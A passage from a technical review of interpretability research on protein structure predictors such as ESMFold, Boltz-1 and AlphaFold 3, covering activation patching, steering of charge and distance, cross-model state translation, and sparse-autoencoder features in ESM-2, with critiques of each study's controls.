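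A value of 0 means no movement toward the donor, and 1 means movement the full distance. Suppose the pair state is two numbers, (1, 1) in the target and (5, 3) in the donor. The difference is (4, 2), with a squared length of 20. If the patched run gives (3, 2), the state has moved by (2, 1), and α = (2 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.5. A patched state of (4, 0) also gives 0.5, although it isn't on the line between the target and the donor. The coefficient doesn't measure this sideways movement, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the patched state is one the network would normally produce.

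Lu and colleagues patched the single state at block 0 of ESMFold. In 400 successful cases, the pair state became much more like the donor's within about ten blocks, then changed slowly. When they patched the pair state at block 0 instead, it drifted back toward the target's.

Lu and colleagues then repeated the single-state patch with seq2pair frozen in blocks 0 to 10, and the pair state no longer moved toward the donor's. Within those blocks, this follows from ESMFold's design, because seq2pair is the only route from the single state to the pair state. The later blocks are more informative, because seq2pair resumed at block 11 and they still report no shift at all. Either seq2pair has too little effect by then to rewrite the pair state, or the single state has lost the donor's information.

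In a related experiment, they removed seq2pair from 15 consecutive blocks after patching the single state at block 0. Hardly any hairpins formed if the removal started in blocks 0 to 7, but the success rate recovered fully once it started after block 12. At least some of the seq2pair updates in blocks 7 to 12 are therefore necessary, because starting the removal at block 7 eliminates them and starting it at block 13 keeps them. In Boltz-1, the success rate recovered once the removal started after block 4, just past the end of the MSA module.

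As a control, Lu and colleagues removed pair2seq instead, which had little effect. They conclude that general damage to the network does not explain the loss of hairpins. The control is fairly weak, because they also found that pair2seq contributes little in early blocks, so removing it there disturbs the network less. The freezing experiment is better evidence if freezing keeps seq2pair's updates at their values from the unpatched run, as seems likely.

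### Steering charge

A patch copies everything in the donor's state, so we can't tell from a successful patch which information produced the hairpin. Lu and colleagues tested the role of charge by adding one direction to the single state. In natural hairpins, residues of opposite charge often face each other across the two strands, and their attraction helps hold the hairpin together.

They computed the direction from 200 helical proteins as a difference of means:

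$$v = \frac{\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}}{\lVert \bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-} \rVert}.$$

Here $\bar s_{+}$ is the average single-state vector for positively charged residues and $\bar s_{-}$ the average for negatively charged ones. Each average was taken first within each amino acid type and then across types, so that common types would not dominate. Using only helical proteins avoided mixing up charge with the distances typical of hairpins.

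In each target, they then added $\alpha v$ to every residue in one helix and subtracted it from every residue in the other:

$$s_i' = s_i + \alpha v \;\;\text{(first helix)}, \qquad s_i' = s_i - \alpha v \;\;\text{(second helix)}.$$

They set α to 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of residues along the charge direction, and applied the change to 15 blocks at a time. In about 500 cases per model, this induced hairpins in ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, mostly when applied to early blocks.

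As controls, Lu and colleagues gave both strands of existing hairpins the same charge. In early blocks, this increased the average distance between the strands by about 10 Å, whether both charges were positive or both negative. Opposite charges on helical targets brought the two sides closer together. Both effects match the behavior of physical charges.

However, the two controls used different targets. The strands of a hairpin are already very close, so almost any disruption will move them apart, while the helical targets have more room to move closer. Separating the effect of charge from the effect of the starting structure would also require putting the same charge on both helices and opposite charges on the strands of hairpins. Adding a random direction of the same size, with opposite signs on the two helices, would show how often such a large change produces hairpins regardless of charge.

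Lu and colleagues also varied the strength of the steering in proteins of up to 40 residues. In all three models, the effect on distance appeared at about 0.4σ, grew steadily and then levelled off. If larger proteins respond similarly, the 3σ used in the main experiment is well past the point where the effect levels off. On their project page, Lu and colleagues show a protein collapsing as opposite charges grow stronger, and suggest that the altered states may by then be unlike any that occurred in training.

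The effect was smallest in Boltz-1, where charge steering can reach the pair state only through the MSA module.

### Steering distance

For the late stage, Lu and colleagues steered the pair state directly. Moving $z_{ij}$ against w, the weight vector of their linear distance probe, lowers the predicted distance as quickly as possible for a given size of change. They chose the residue pairs that would face each other if the two helices were the strands of a hairpin, and changed both vectors for each pair:

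$$z'_{ij} = z_{ij} - \alpha\,\hat w, \qquad \alpha = 20\sigma.$$

Here $\hat w$ is w scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of pair vectors along it. The target distance was 5.5 Å, typical of facing residues in two antiparallel strands. Steering ten blocks at a time reduced distances between the two sides and produced hairpins in all three models, most often when applied to middle to late blocks. In the ESMFold-only version, Lu and colleagues report that hydrogen bonds formed in at most around 40% of cases, when they steered blocks 20 to 35.

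A shift of 20σ is very large because it changes the probe's output by 20 standard deviations of its own predictions. If that standard deviation were 10 Å, the predicted distance would fall by 200 Å, while moving a pair from 15 Å to 5.5 Å requires a change of only 9.5 Å. As written, the formula subtracts a fixed amount, so it does not bring the prediction to 5.5 Å or any other chosen distance. The shift could also outweigh the rest of the pair vector. If the vector's 128 numbers varied equally and independently, a typical vector would lie about 11σ from the average across all 128 dimensions.

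The experiment shows that later parts of the network respond to this direction by moving residues closer together, but not that they use it as a distance in ångströms. To show that, a researcher would need to use much smaller shifts and check whether the output distances change by the amount the probe predicts.

The intervention also includes information that did not come from the probe, because the researchers specified the contact pattern of a hairpin when they chose which pairs to bring together. Applying the same shift to an equal number of other pairs would show how much of the effect depends on that pattern.

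### A strand direction that does not produce strands

Steering can fail even when a probe works well. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to change secondary structure through Boltz-1's single state. They trained linear classifiers on 389 proteins to recognise helix, strand and coil (any residue in neither a helix nor a strand). They used the classifiers' weights as steering directions in 97 other proteins, at 13 Pairformer blocks.

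Adding the helix direction at the last block raised the share of helical residues by 3.9 percentage points more than adding a random direction of the same size, and adding the coil direction raised the share of coil by 6.1 points. The strand direction identified strands in the same 97 proteins with an F1 score of 0.78 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Yet adding it barely changed the share of strand residues, which rose by no more than 0.3 points at any of the 13 blocks. At the last block, it turned helix into coil.

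Jedryszek and colleagues suggest that this is because strands depend on pairing between residues, which the pair state represents, and the single state cannot update the pair state within the Pairformer. Their explanation fits the hairpins that Lu and colleagues produced in Boltz-1 by steering the pair state. A simpler explanation is also possible, because DSSP counts a residue as part of a strand only if it bonds with another strand, and a direction added to the single state does not specify which residues should pair. Steering the pair state on the same 97 proteins would help test the first explanation.

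Jedryszek and colleagues used better controls than the earlier steering experiments did. They started the diffusion module from the same random noise in every condition, so differences between runs come from the steering. They also compared the effects with those of 19 random directions. The added vectors were 15–19% as long as the average single-state vector at the last block, and the average pLDDT stayed near 74.

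They also tried to remove the helix and coil directions from the single state. This changed the shares of helix and coil by at most 0.4 points, even though adding the same directions had a clear effect. In a stronger test, they made the average vectors for helix, strand and coil equal within each protein, and the overall amounts of helix and coil again hardly changed. But in a separate check, after the same kind of erasure, a classifier that could use products of the inputs still recognised helix with an AUROC of 0.65, down from 0.94. The experiment therefore does not show whether Boltz-1 needs this information in the single state. The pair state, which they did not change, may also contain the information it needs.

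### From the late pair state to the structure

The pair state can affect ESMFold's output through the pair2seq bias or by feeding directly into the structure module. When Lu and colleagues patched the pair state at block 27, attention to contacts found only in the donor rose by up to 400%, while attention to contacts found only in the target fell. However, removing the pair2seq bias after the patch led to only slightly fewer hairpins, so most of the pair state's late effect on the hairpin seems to go through the structure module.

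To test this second route, Lu and colleagues multiplied the final pair state of 600 proteins by a factor between 0 and 2 just before the structure module, leaving the single state unchanged. Larger factors expanded the predicted structure and smaller ones contracted it. Over the full range, the average distance between residues changed by about 15 Å in ESMFold, 20 Å in OpenFold and 13 Å in Boltz-1, where the pair state goes to a diffusion module instead of a structure module. Multiplying the single state by the same factors had no detectable effect.

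Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the structure module uses the pair state as geometric information. In ESMFold and OpenFold, the expansion at factors above 1 supports this interpretation. Contraction at factors below 1 is less informative, because a factor near 0 erases everything in the pair state, and a network with no pair information might produce a compact structure by default. This caveat applies to most of the change in Boltz-1, which happened at factors below 1.

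That changing the single state had no effect is weak evidence that the structure module doesn't use it. Many network components rescale their input vectors to a standard length before using them, so multiplying those vectors by a constant makes no difference. Replacing the final single state with one from another protein would be a better test.

### Substituting one model's pair state for another's

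If late pair states in different models represent the same geometry, it might be possible to translate one into another. Lu and colleagues ran the same proteins through two models, A and B, and matched the pair vectors for the same residues at the same block. They then fitted a map called whitened Procrustes alignment:

$$P = \Sigma_A^{-1/2}\, R\, \Sigma_B^{1/2}.$$

$\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariance matrices of the two sets of vectors. The first factor rescales model A's vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. R is the rotation that best matches them to model B's rescaled vectors, and the last factor restores model B's scale. A rotation cannot stretch or drop individual directions, which makes it harder for the map to fit accidental patterns. With shuffled residue pairs, less restricted linear maps still had an R² of about 0.1 to 0.25, while whitened Procrustes did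 no better than a random rotation.

With the correct pairs, the map from OpenFold to ESMFold had an R² of about 0.9 after the early blocks, and the map from Boltz-1 to ESMFold had an R² of about 0.75. Lu and colleagues then patched the translated donor states into ESMFold. The best success rates at a single block were about 22% for ESMFold's own states, 15% for OpenFold's and 10% for Boltz-1's. As before, the patches worked only in late blocks. This held for all six directions among the three models, though success rates were lower in some directions.

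Boltz-1's translated states worked less than half as often as ESMFold's own, so Lu and colleagues go too far in calling them functionally interchangeable. The results show that a rotation and rescaling preserve enough information to produce a hairpin, but it is less clear that the models share an internal method. They predict similar structures, and their training encourages pair states from which a linear layer can read distances, so their late pair states should align to some extent however each network computed them. To test this explanation, one could build a pair state for ESMFold from the donor's distances alone and patch it in. If it worked as well as the translated states, shared distances would be enough to explain the result.

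*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) used translation to improve predictions of complexes. Its method, SoupFold, combines final pair states from AlphaFold 3, ESMFold2 and two similar models, Protenix and OpenDDE. One model serves as the anchor. For each of the others, a small neural network translates one pair vector at a time into the anchor's format. SoupFold averages the translated states and the anchor's own with equal weight, and the anchor's diffusion module generates a structure from the average. Only the translation networks need training.

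The table gives success rates in percent for each anchor alone and then with SoupFold. For protein complexes, success means a DockQ of at least 0.23. The last column covers molecular glues, which are small molecules that hold two proteins together. Success there means that both the protein interface and the position of the small molecule are right.

| Anchor | Antibody–antigen (170 interfaces) | Protein–protein (274) | Protein–ligand (526) | Molecular glue (88 complexes) |
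|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protenix | 48 → 62 | 74 → 78 | 63 → 66 | 28 → 36 |
| ESMFold2 | 52 → 63 | 76 → 78 | 64 → 68 | 31 → 40 |
| OpenDDE | 59 → 68 | 74 → 78 | 55 → 64 | 32 → 27 |

The largest gain, for Protenix on antibodies, was 24 more successes out of 170. Few of these gains were in highly accurate predictions (DockQ of 0.80 or more), where Protenix improved only from 22.9% to 23.5% and ESMFold2 did not improve. With OpenDDE as the anchor, SoupFold lost four of the 88 molecular-glue complexes.

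Jang and colleagues found that pair states from different models were more alike when the models predicted similar structures, as one would expect if the states mainly represent the predicted structure. Where the models disagree, the average can include information that the anchor lacks. In some molecular-glue cases, SoupFold succeeded even though every model failed on its own over more than a hundred samples.

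SoupFold provides better evidence than hairpin patching that translated states retain useful detail, because its predictions have to match experimental structures. But the anchor's own state remains in the average, so the method doesn't show that a translated state can fully replace it. The translation networks are also more flexible than a rotation, so their success is weaker evidence that the original states are arranged alike.

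### Transplanting confidence in AlphaFold 3

Feldman and Skolnick also used patching, but to study how certain AlphaFold 3 is about distances. They measured certainty with the entropy of the distogram. For a pair of residues with probability $p_c$ in distance bin c,

$$H_{ij} = -\sum_{c=1}^{64} p_{c}\log p_{c}.$$

Entropy is 0 when all the probability is in one bin. With natural logarithms, its maximum is log 64 = 4.16, when the probability is spread evenly over all 64 bins.

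In the first experiment, they took the pair vectors from the end of AlphaFold 3's last trunk pass, shifted each one by one standard deviation along a principal component, and applied the distogram head to the result. Shifting along the first component raised average entropy by 0.0044 in the 40 most accurately predicted test proteins and by 0.0133 in the 40 least accurate. Shifting along the second component lowered average entropy by 0.0198. They conclude that these components causally control the model's certainty, and that accurate predictions are geometrically more stable.

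All these effects are less than half a percent of the maximum entropy. They are also hard to interpret. AlphaFold 3's distogram head is linear up to the final softmax, so adding the same vector to every pair adds the same 64 numbers to every pair's scores. Nearly any direction would therefore change the entropy somewhat, so how large the effect is compared with that of a random direction matters more than whether there is one. Feldman and Skolnick used random directions of matching size as a baseline.

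The softmax could also explain why poor predictions changed more. In a distogram with only two bins, lowering the score of the more likely bin by 0.1 raises entropy by about 0.005 if that bin's probability was 0.99, and by about 0.022 if it was 0.80. The same change in scores usually has less effect on a distribution that is already concentrated in one bin, whatever the network has learned about the protein.

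In the second experiment, Feldman and Skolnick replaced the pair states of poorly predicted proteins with the pair state of a protein that AlphaFold 3 had predicted almost perfectly (a TM-score of 0.999). Average entropy fell by 0.268, which they take as evidence that certainty can transfer between unrelated proteins.

But the distogram head computes each distance from only the two vectors for that pair, so once the donor's vectors replace the target's, it must give exactly the donor's distogram for those pairs. Entropy dropped because the donor's distogram was more certain than the target's. No later part of AlphaFold 3 had to process the transplanted state further or combine it with information about the target, whereas in the hairpin experiments the rest of the trunk still had to run.

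The new distogram is also no more correct for the target. It describes a different protein, so it gives high probability to distances that the target presumably doesn't have. Measuring correctness would require checking how much probability the patched distogram gives to the target's true distances, or passing the patched state to the diffusion module and comparing the result with the experimental structure.

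In unaltered runs, a model's certainty gives some indication of its accuracy. Feldman and Skolnick tested AlphaFold 3 on 46 pairs of structures in which part of a protein adopts two different folds. AlphaFold 3 predicted nearly the same structure for both members of a pair, with an average difference of 2.0 Å in the part that switches folds. Its predictions for that part differed from the experimental structures by 7.4 Å on average. The distogram's entropy was 2.25 in that part and 1.39 in the rest of the same proteins, so the distogram was less certain where AlphaFold 3 tended to be wrong. Patching can break this relationship by changing the entropy without correcting the structure.

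### Chains and ligands in Boltz-1

The hairpin and charge experiments concern short motifs within one chain. *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?*, a 2026 workshop study of Boltz-1, examines complexes of several molecules. It splits the pair state into pairs within one chain and pairs between different chains, then uses ablation, probes and patching to test what each part does. The study finds that within-chain pairs represent the shape of each chain, between-chain pairs control how the molecules are arranged relative to each other, and the single state holds atomic detail within each token.

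Linear probing also showed that the MSA module supplies most of the information about distances within a chain, while information about distances between chains builds up later, over the Pairformer blocks in every recycling pass. The within-chain result fits the patching experiments in Boltz-1, where patching the pair state could produce a hairpin from the beginning of the Pairformer. The between-chain result suggests that the timing of the two stages in single chains may not carry over to complexes.

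The study describes how Boltz-1's representations change with depth as "Mix–Compress–Refine". Feldman and Skolnick found a similar pattern in AlphaFold 3's pair states, which they averaged over each protein. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation in these averages rose from 16 before the MSA module to 32 after it, then fell to 19 after the first pass through the Pairformer and 17 after the last.

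The patching experiment in *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* swaps states between a protein's ligand-free (apo) and ligand-bound (holo) forms. Binding a ligand can change the shape of a protein's backbone. According to the study, the trunk does not fully settle these changes. It passes on within-chain and between-chain pairs that can be partly inconsistent, and the diffusion module has to reconcile them. The study's abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how common or how large the inconsistencies are.

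If AlphaFold 3 behaves the same way, its distogram would miss part of a ligand's effect on the structure, because the distogram head uses the pair state before the diffusion module runs. Experiments on ligand binding would then need to generate complete structures from the patched states.

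## Structural features in the language model that feeds ESMFold

Researchers studied ESM-2, the language model that feeds ESMFold's trunk, before they tried to interpret the trunk itself. ESM-2 has one vector per residue at each layer and no pair state, so language-model methods apply to it unchanged. Its vocabulary is the amino acids, so it outputs a score for each one at every position. Researchers can also compare its vectors with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked features such as binding sites and domains along each protein's sequence.

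### Sparse autoencoders

A single entry of an ESM-2 vector, often called a neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated properties. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those combinations. For a residue's vector x, it computes

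$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 .$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives a score to each feature in a dictionary with more features than x has dimensions. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction per feature and adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their scores. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}$, the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Some SAEs replace TopK with a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most scores to zero.

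The loss doesn't refer to biology, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) did this for the smallest ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters. They trained an SAE on each of the model's six layers, expanding 320 numbers per residue into about 10,000 features, and compared where each feature was active with 433 kinds of Swiss-Prot annotation.

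Simon and Zou used an F1 score, but calculated precision per residue and recall per domain. They did this because a feature may be active at only two conserved positions in a domain hundreds of residues long, which gives it very low recall if every residue counts. One such feature, for an enzyme family called tyrosine recombinases, had a recall of 0.011 when calculated per residue and 1.0 when calculated per domain.

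In the best layer, 2,548 features had an F1 above 0.5 with at least one annotation, while no layer had more than 46 such neurons. The features covered up to 143 different annotations, compared with 15 for the neurons. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs, no feature matched an annotation, although hundreds still matched single amino acids.

The raw counts exaggerate the advantage over neurons because the dictionary is 32 times larger. The counts amount to about 25% of features and 14% of neurons. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, found a much smaller gap with a different test. For each of 110 Swiss-Prot annotations, they picked the best single unit and measured how well it separated annotated residues from others in the same proteins. In the 8-million-parameter model, the average AUROC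 was 0.845 for InterPLM's features, 0.833 for entries of the vectors that the SAE decomposes, and 0.877 for hidden units in ESM-2's feed-forward layers. This test penalizes sparse features, since a feature active at only two positions in a domain misses nearly all the annotated residues. The measured advantage of SAE features over neurons therefore depends heavily on the score used.

In 2025, Adams, Bai and colleagues released InterProt, a second set of SAEs, for the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, 2025) uses these SAEs and reports that they cover every fourth layer from 4 to 32. Each SAE has 4,096 features, of which 64 are active at a time. An online viewer shows the proteins that activate a feature most strongly. Nainani and colleagues labelled features by looking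 for a motif or domain shared among the top 20 proteins.

### SAEs on ESMFold's own encoder

ESMFold uses the 3-billion-parameter version, not either of these models. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layers 18 and 36 of that version, using 10 million sequences containing 2.5 billion residues. Layer 36 is the last layer and has by far the largest weight in the average that ESMFold's trunk receives.

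They also tried a nested design, the Matryoshka SAE. It orders the features and requires the first m of them to reconstruct the vector on their own, for several values of m:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in M}\big\lVert x-\hat x^{(m)}\big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat x^{(m)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(m)}\,z_{1:m} + b .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an extra term that reduces the number of features that never activate. One dictionary had 10,240 features in four groups of roughly 20, 160, 1,280 and 8,780. The first group has to reconstruct the activations passably on its own, which should push its features towards broad properties and leave details to the later groups.

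The nested design made little difference on Swiss-Prot annotations. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Matryoshka and ordinary TopK SAEs each matched 233 of 476 annotations with an F1 above 0.5. Model size mattered far more, since SAEs of the same size on the 8-million-parameter model matched only 72 and 95 annotations. The larger model's Matryoshka SAE matched 75% of domain annotations but only 16% of short motifs.

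To test whether the features preserve the information ESMFold needs, Parsan and colleagues replaced layer 36 with its SAE reconstruction and ran the structure prediction. They removed all the other layers to keep information from bypassing the SAE. They used the 17 of 34 CASP14 targets that had at most 700 residues and that ESMFold predicted to within 10 Å. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between backbones.

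| Structures compared | RMSD (Å) |
|---|---|
| Experiment and normal ESMFold | 3.1 ± 2.5 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with no ESM-2 layers | 15.1 ± 5.9 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with layer 36 only | 2.9 ± 2.1 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with layer 36 rebuilt by the SAE | 3.2 ± 2.6 |
| ESMFold with layer 36 only and with layer 36 rebuilt | 3.1 ± 4.4 |

Average accuracy hardly changed when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real vectors. The last row is less reassuring, although Parsan and colleagues also take it as confirmation that the structural information survived. On average, the reconstruction changed ESMFold's prediction by as much as that prediction already differed from experiment. The standard deviation was larger than the mean, which implies that a few structures changed a lot while most changed little. The filter also removed the hardest targets for ESMFold, where a small loss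 of information might matter more.

In a further test, they varied the number of active features per residue. Between 8 and 32 were enough for ESMFold to predict reasonably good structures. Language modelling needed more. With an SAE on layer 18, ESM-2's predictions of hidden amino acids recovered fully only with more than about 100 active features. The two results come from different layers, so they are not directly comparable. ESMFold's trunk also receives each residue's amino-acid type separately, so the SAE does not have to preserve it. Eight active features also carry more information than their eight values, because which eight are active is itself informative.

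### Steering solvent exposure

Parsan and colleagues then used one feature to change a prediction. The feature, from the first group of the Matryoshka SAE, correlated with hydrophobicity, the tendency of a residue to avoid water. For myoglobin, a compact oxygen-storing protein, they subtracted a multiple of the feature's decoder direction from layer 36 without changing the amino-acid sequence. The predicted surface area exposed to water rose by 31.5%, from 8,370 to 11,009 Å², and the backbone moved by 2.76 Å.

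This is the expected direction, since proteins tend to bury hydrophobic residues and expose the rest. But a protein that partly unfolds also exposes more surface, so many kinds of damage could have the same effect. Steering the other way gives some evidence against that explanation, because it left the exposed area within 3% of its original value at moderate strengths, though at the highest strength the area rose by 16%.

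Parsan and colleagues also steered four randomly chosen features. Three of them changed the exposed area by exactly 0.00% at every strength. This would be surprising if the altered vectors had gone straight into ESMFold, since almost any change should move the atoms slightly. ESMFold may instead have received a sequence decoded from ESM-2 after steering, and that sequence may have matched the original. If so, the controls don't test the more interesting claim that the feature changes the structure while the sequence is fixed. Adding random vectors of the same size to layer 36, in many proteins, would test it.

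Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that a simple linear probe might have found an equally good steering direction. Their experiments also test only which information in ESM-2's last layer is enough for a good prediction. They do not examine what the trunk's 48 blocks do with that information, or any of the pair state. Later work applied SAEs to the trunk's states.

### Reading contacts from attention

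Each attention head in ESM-2 computes an L × L grid of weights, which is the closest thing the model has to a pair state. Some of these grids resemble contact maps. The review *From conservation scores to language models* cites an analysis of protein language models in which up to 63% of a head's strong attention weights linked residues that are close in space, compared with 1.3% expected by chance.

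Rao and colleagues turned this into a contact predictor in 2021 with logistic regression,

$$P(\text{contact}_{ij}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_h \beta_h \tilde A^{h}_{ij}\Big), \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij} - \frac{A_{i\cdot}A_{\cdot j}}{A_{\cdot\cdot}},$$

where $A^h$ is head h's grid made symmetric, a dot stands for a sum over that index, and σ converts the total into a probability. The subtraction, called average product correction, removes the part of a score that comes from residues i and j having high scores with everything. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, reports that about 102 of the 660 heads in ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2, kept a nonzero weight.

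The regression needs known structures to fit its weights. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues proposed the categorical Jacobian, which needs none. It measures how much changing one residue alters the model's predictions at another:

1. Run ESM-2 on the original sequence and record the score $\ell_{j,a}$ of every amino acid a at every position j.
2. Replace the residue at position i with another amino acid a′, run the model again, and record the changes $J_{i,a',j,a} = \ell^{\,i\to a'}_{j,a} - \ell_{j,a}$.
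3. Repeat for all 19 alternatives at all L positions.
4. Centre the values, then reduce the 20 × 20 table for each pair (i, j) to one number by taking the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
5. Apply the average product correction and make the grid symmetric. The highest scores are the predicted contacts.

In the earlier hairpin example, replacing the lysine at position 8 with a negatively charged residue might lower the score for glutamate at position 5. A large change in score suggests that the two positions vary together in evolution. Parsan and colleagues applied the method to 50 proteins and found that contacts from their SAE reconstructions were about as accurate as those from the original model.

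The categorical Jacobian takes 19L + 1 runs of the model for a protein of L residues, or 5,701 runs for 300 residues. Thorstenson replaced it with a single run by averaging the corrected grids of the ten attention heads that best predicted contacts in ten proteins of known structure. Precision was the share of true contacts among the L/2 highest-scoring pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart. To limit the risk that ESM-2 had learned the test proteins' contacts in training, Thorstenson used 29 proteins released after its training data and without close relatives in a large sequence database. With the 3-billion-parameter model, precision was 0.463 for the averaged heads and 0.369 for the categorical Jacobian.

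Choosing the right heads matters more than how they are combined. For the 650-million-parameter model, averaging all the heads gave only 0.163, while a logistic regression did as well as the ten-head average when both used 50 labelled proteins. On Zhang and colleagues' older benchmark, the same model scored 0.762 with averaged heads and 0.733 with the Jacobian. Thorstenson treats the drop of 30 to 36 points on the newer proteins as an upper limit on the effect of memorised sequences, because the newer proteins may also be harder. The two benchmarks also define contacts differently, one by alpha carbons and the other by the first carbon of the side chain.

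Thorstenson also looked for the layers that hold the contact information. The best heads in the 650-million-parameter model are mostly in layers 28 to 32 of 33. Thorstenson ablated one layer at a time by replacing its vectors with their average over many proteins, then computed the categorical Jacobian. Precision fell from 0.733 to 0.680 when layer 32 was ablated, 0.670 for layer 28, 0.659 for layer 24 and 0.605 for layer 16. Thorstenson concludes that contact information builds up gradually across layers.

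The numbers don't fit the described procedure. If every position at layer 16 had the same average vector, later layers would have no information about the sequence, and precision should fall to chance. A precision of 0.605 suggests that the ablation removed only part of the state, so the experiment is weak evidence about depth until someone repeats it.

These methods show that ESM-2 computes something close to a contact map, but not that ESMFold uses that map. Unless the optional attention maps are switched on, the trunk receives only the residue vectors. But attention shapes those vectors, so they may contain some of the same pairwise information in a form that seq2pair can use.

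### Which features produce a contact prediction

Nainani and colleagues asked which SAE features are necessary for ESM-2 to predict contacts. They used InterProt's SAEs and a behaviour that Zhang and colleagues discovered. ESM-2 fails to predict the contacts between two segments that are far apart in the sequence but touch in the folded structure if the rest of the protein is hidden. As more residues around the segments are revealed, the prediction suddenly succeeds.

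They chose two proteins with such a jump. Contact recovery is the total predicted contact probability between the two segments, divided by the total when the whole sequence is visible. In MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, revealing two more residues raised recovery from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, a yeast enzyme that untangles DNA, revealing four raised it from 0.06 to 0.86.

The two inputs for each protein are nearly identical, so they suit activation patching. Nainani and colleagues estimated, for each feature at each position, how much recovery would fall if its activation in the successful run were replaced with its value from the failed run. Because there were about 13 million activations to rank, they used gradients instead of a separate run for each one. They then kept the highest-ranked activations and set all others to their failed-run values. Keeping 2,401 activations in MetXA (0.022%) and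 1,801 in TOP2 (0.015%) was enough to preserve 70% of the successful run's recovery.

The small set, 0.02% of ESM-2's features, explains the jump but not all of contact prediction. The two inputs differ by only a few residues, so most activations are nearly the same in both runs, and patching them changes little. The unpatched part of the calculation still depends on everything the inputs have in common.

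Nainani and colleagues also found the smallest sufficient set of features within single layers, so that they could label the features by hand. The last column shows how much recovery fell when they removed the labelled features, as a share of the recovery that the layer's SAE had to account for.

| Protein | Layer | Activations needed | Labelled | Labelled features detect | Loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
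| MetXA | 4 | 30 | 10 | Short motifs | 35% |
| MetXA | 8 | 11 | 5 | Domains | 47% |
| MetXA | 12 | 50 | 8 | Domains | 38% |
| TOP2 | 4 | 29 | 13 | Short motifs | 19% |
| TOP2 | 12 | 18 | 5 | Domains | 31% |
| TOP2 | 16 | 25 | 6 | Domains | 16% |

A typical motif feature in layer 4 is active two places before an isoleucine. In MetXA it switched on at position 131 when the isoleucine at 133 became visible. Features in later layers respond to whole families of domains, such as the alpha/beta hydrolase fold that MetXA has. Across a broad set of proteins, at least 17 of 23 domain features separated proteins with the feature's domain from others of similar length with an AUROC above 0.95.

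Nainani and colleagues also tested the links between layers. They set a motif feature to its value from the failed run, recorded how a later domain feature changed, and then applied only that change in a fresh run. Several motif features affected contact recovery through the hydrolase feature. They propose that ESM-2 first detects short motifs, uses them to recognise the domain, and then predicts contacts typical of that domain.

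The proposal fits the labelled features, but these make up only 47 of the 163 activations in the table. The labels may also be misleading. In layer 12 for MetXA, removing features for other domains reduced recovery by 29%, while removing the hydrolase feature reduced it by only 8%. One of the features for other domains responds most strongly to WD40 domains, which have a very different fold. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds, but the examples that activate a feature most strongly may be a poor guide to its role in a protein where it is weakly active. The SAE also misses important information. In layer 8 for TOP2, the part of the vectors that it failed to reconstruct was enough by itself to reach the target recovery.

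### Labelling features by geometry

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) labelled features of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 by the local shape of the backbone, because database labels such as "hydrolase" describe families rather than the shapes ESMFold has to predict. For each residue, they described a window of 21 residues with 44 numbers, including curvature, twist, nearby contacts and rough amino-acid composition. For each feature, they then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature was active.

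In layer 4, geometry predicted 93% of the features better than shuffled labels did, compared with 61% for database annotations of individual residues. But most of the predictions were poor. Setlur and colleagues scored them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is about 0.01 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Of the features that passed the test in layer 4, 82% scored below 0.3 and only 6% above 0.6.

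Geometric labels are most useful for separating features that share a database label. Four features in layer 4 matched the same ATPase domain, but in an example protein each was active in a different part of the domain, such as the middle of a group of helices or the connections between helices.

This describes the features in more detail but does not change their interpretation much. A feature that detects a sequence motif will also correlate with geometry if the motif usually forms the same shape, and sequence motifs alone predicted 78% of the layer 4 features better than chance. Most of the structures were AlphaFold predictions. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the argument circular, although they checked a small subset against experimental structures.

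They also switched off 200 features, and for many of them this shifted the associated geometric property of ESM-2's predicted contacts more than switching off control features did. This is better evidence that the features have a structural role. But the experiment used the smallest ESM-2, which predicts contacts badly. Its precision from the categorical Jacobian is 0.234 on Thorstenson's version of the older benchmark, compared with 0.742 for the model inside ESMFold. Repeating the experiment on the larger model, with ESMFold's predicted structure as the output, would be more informative.

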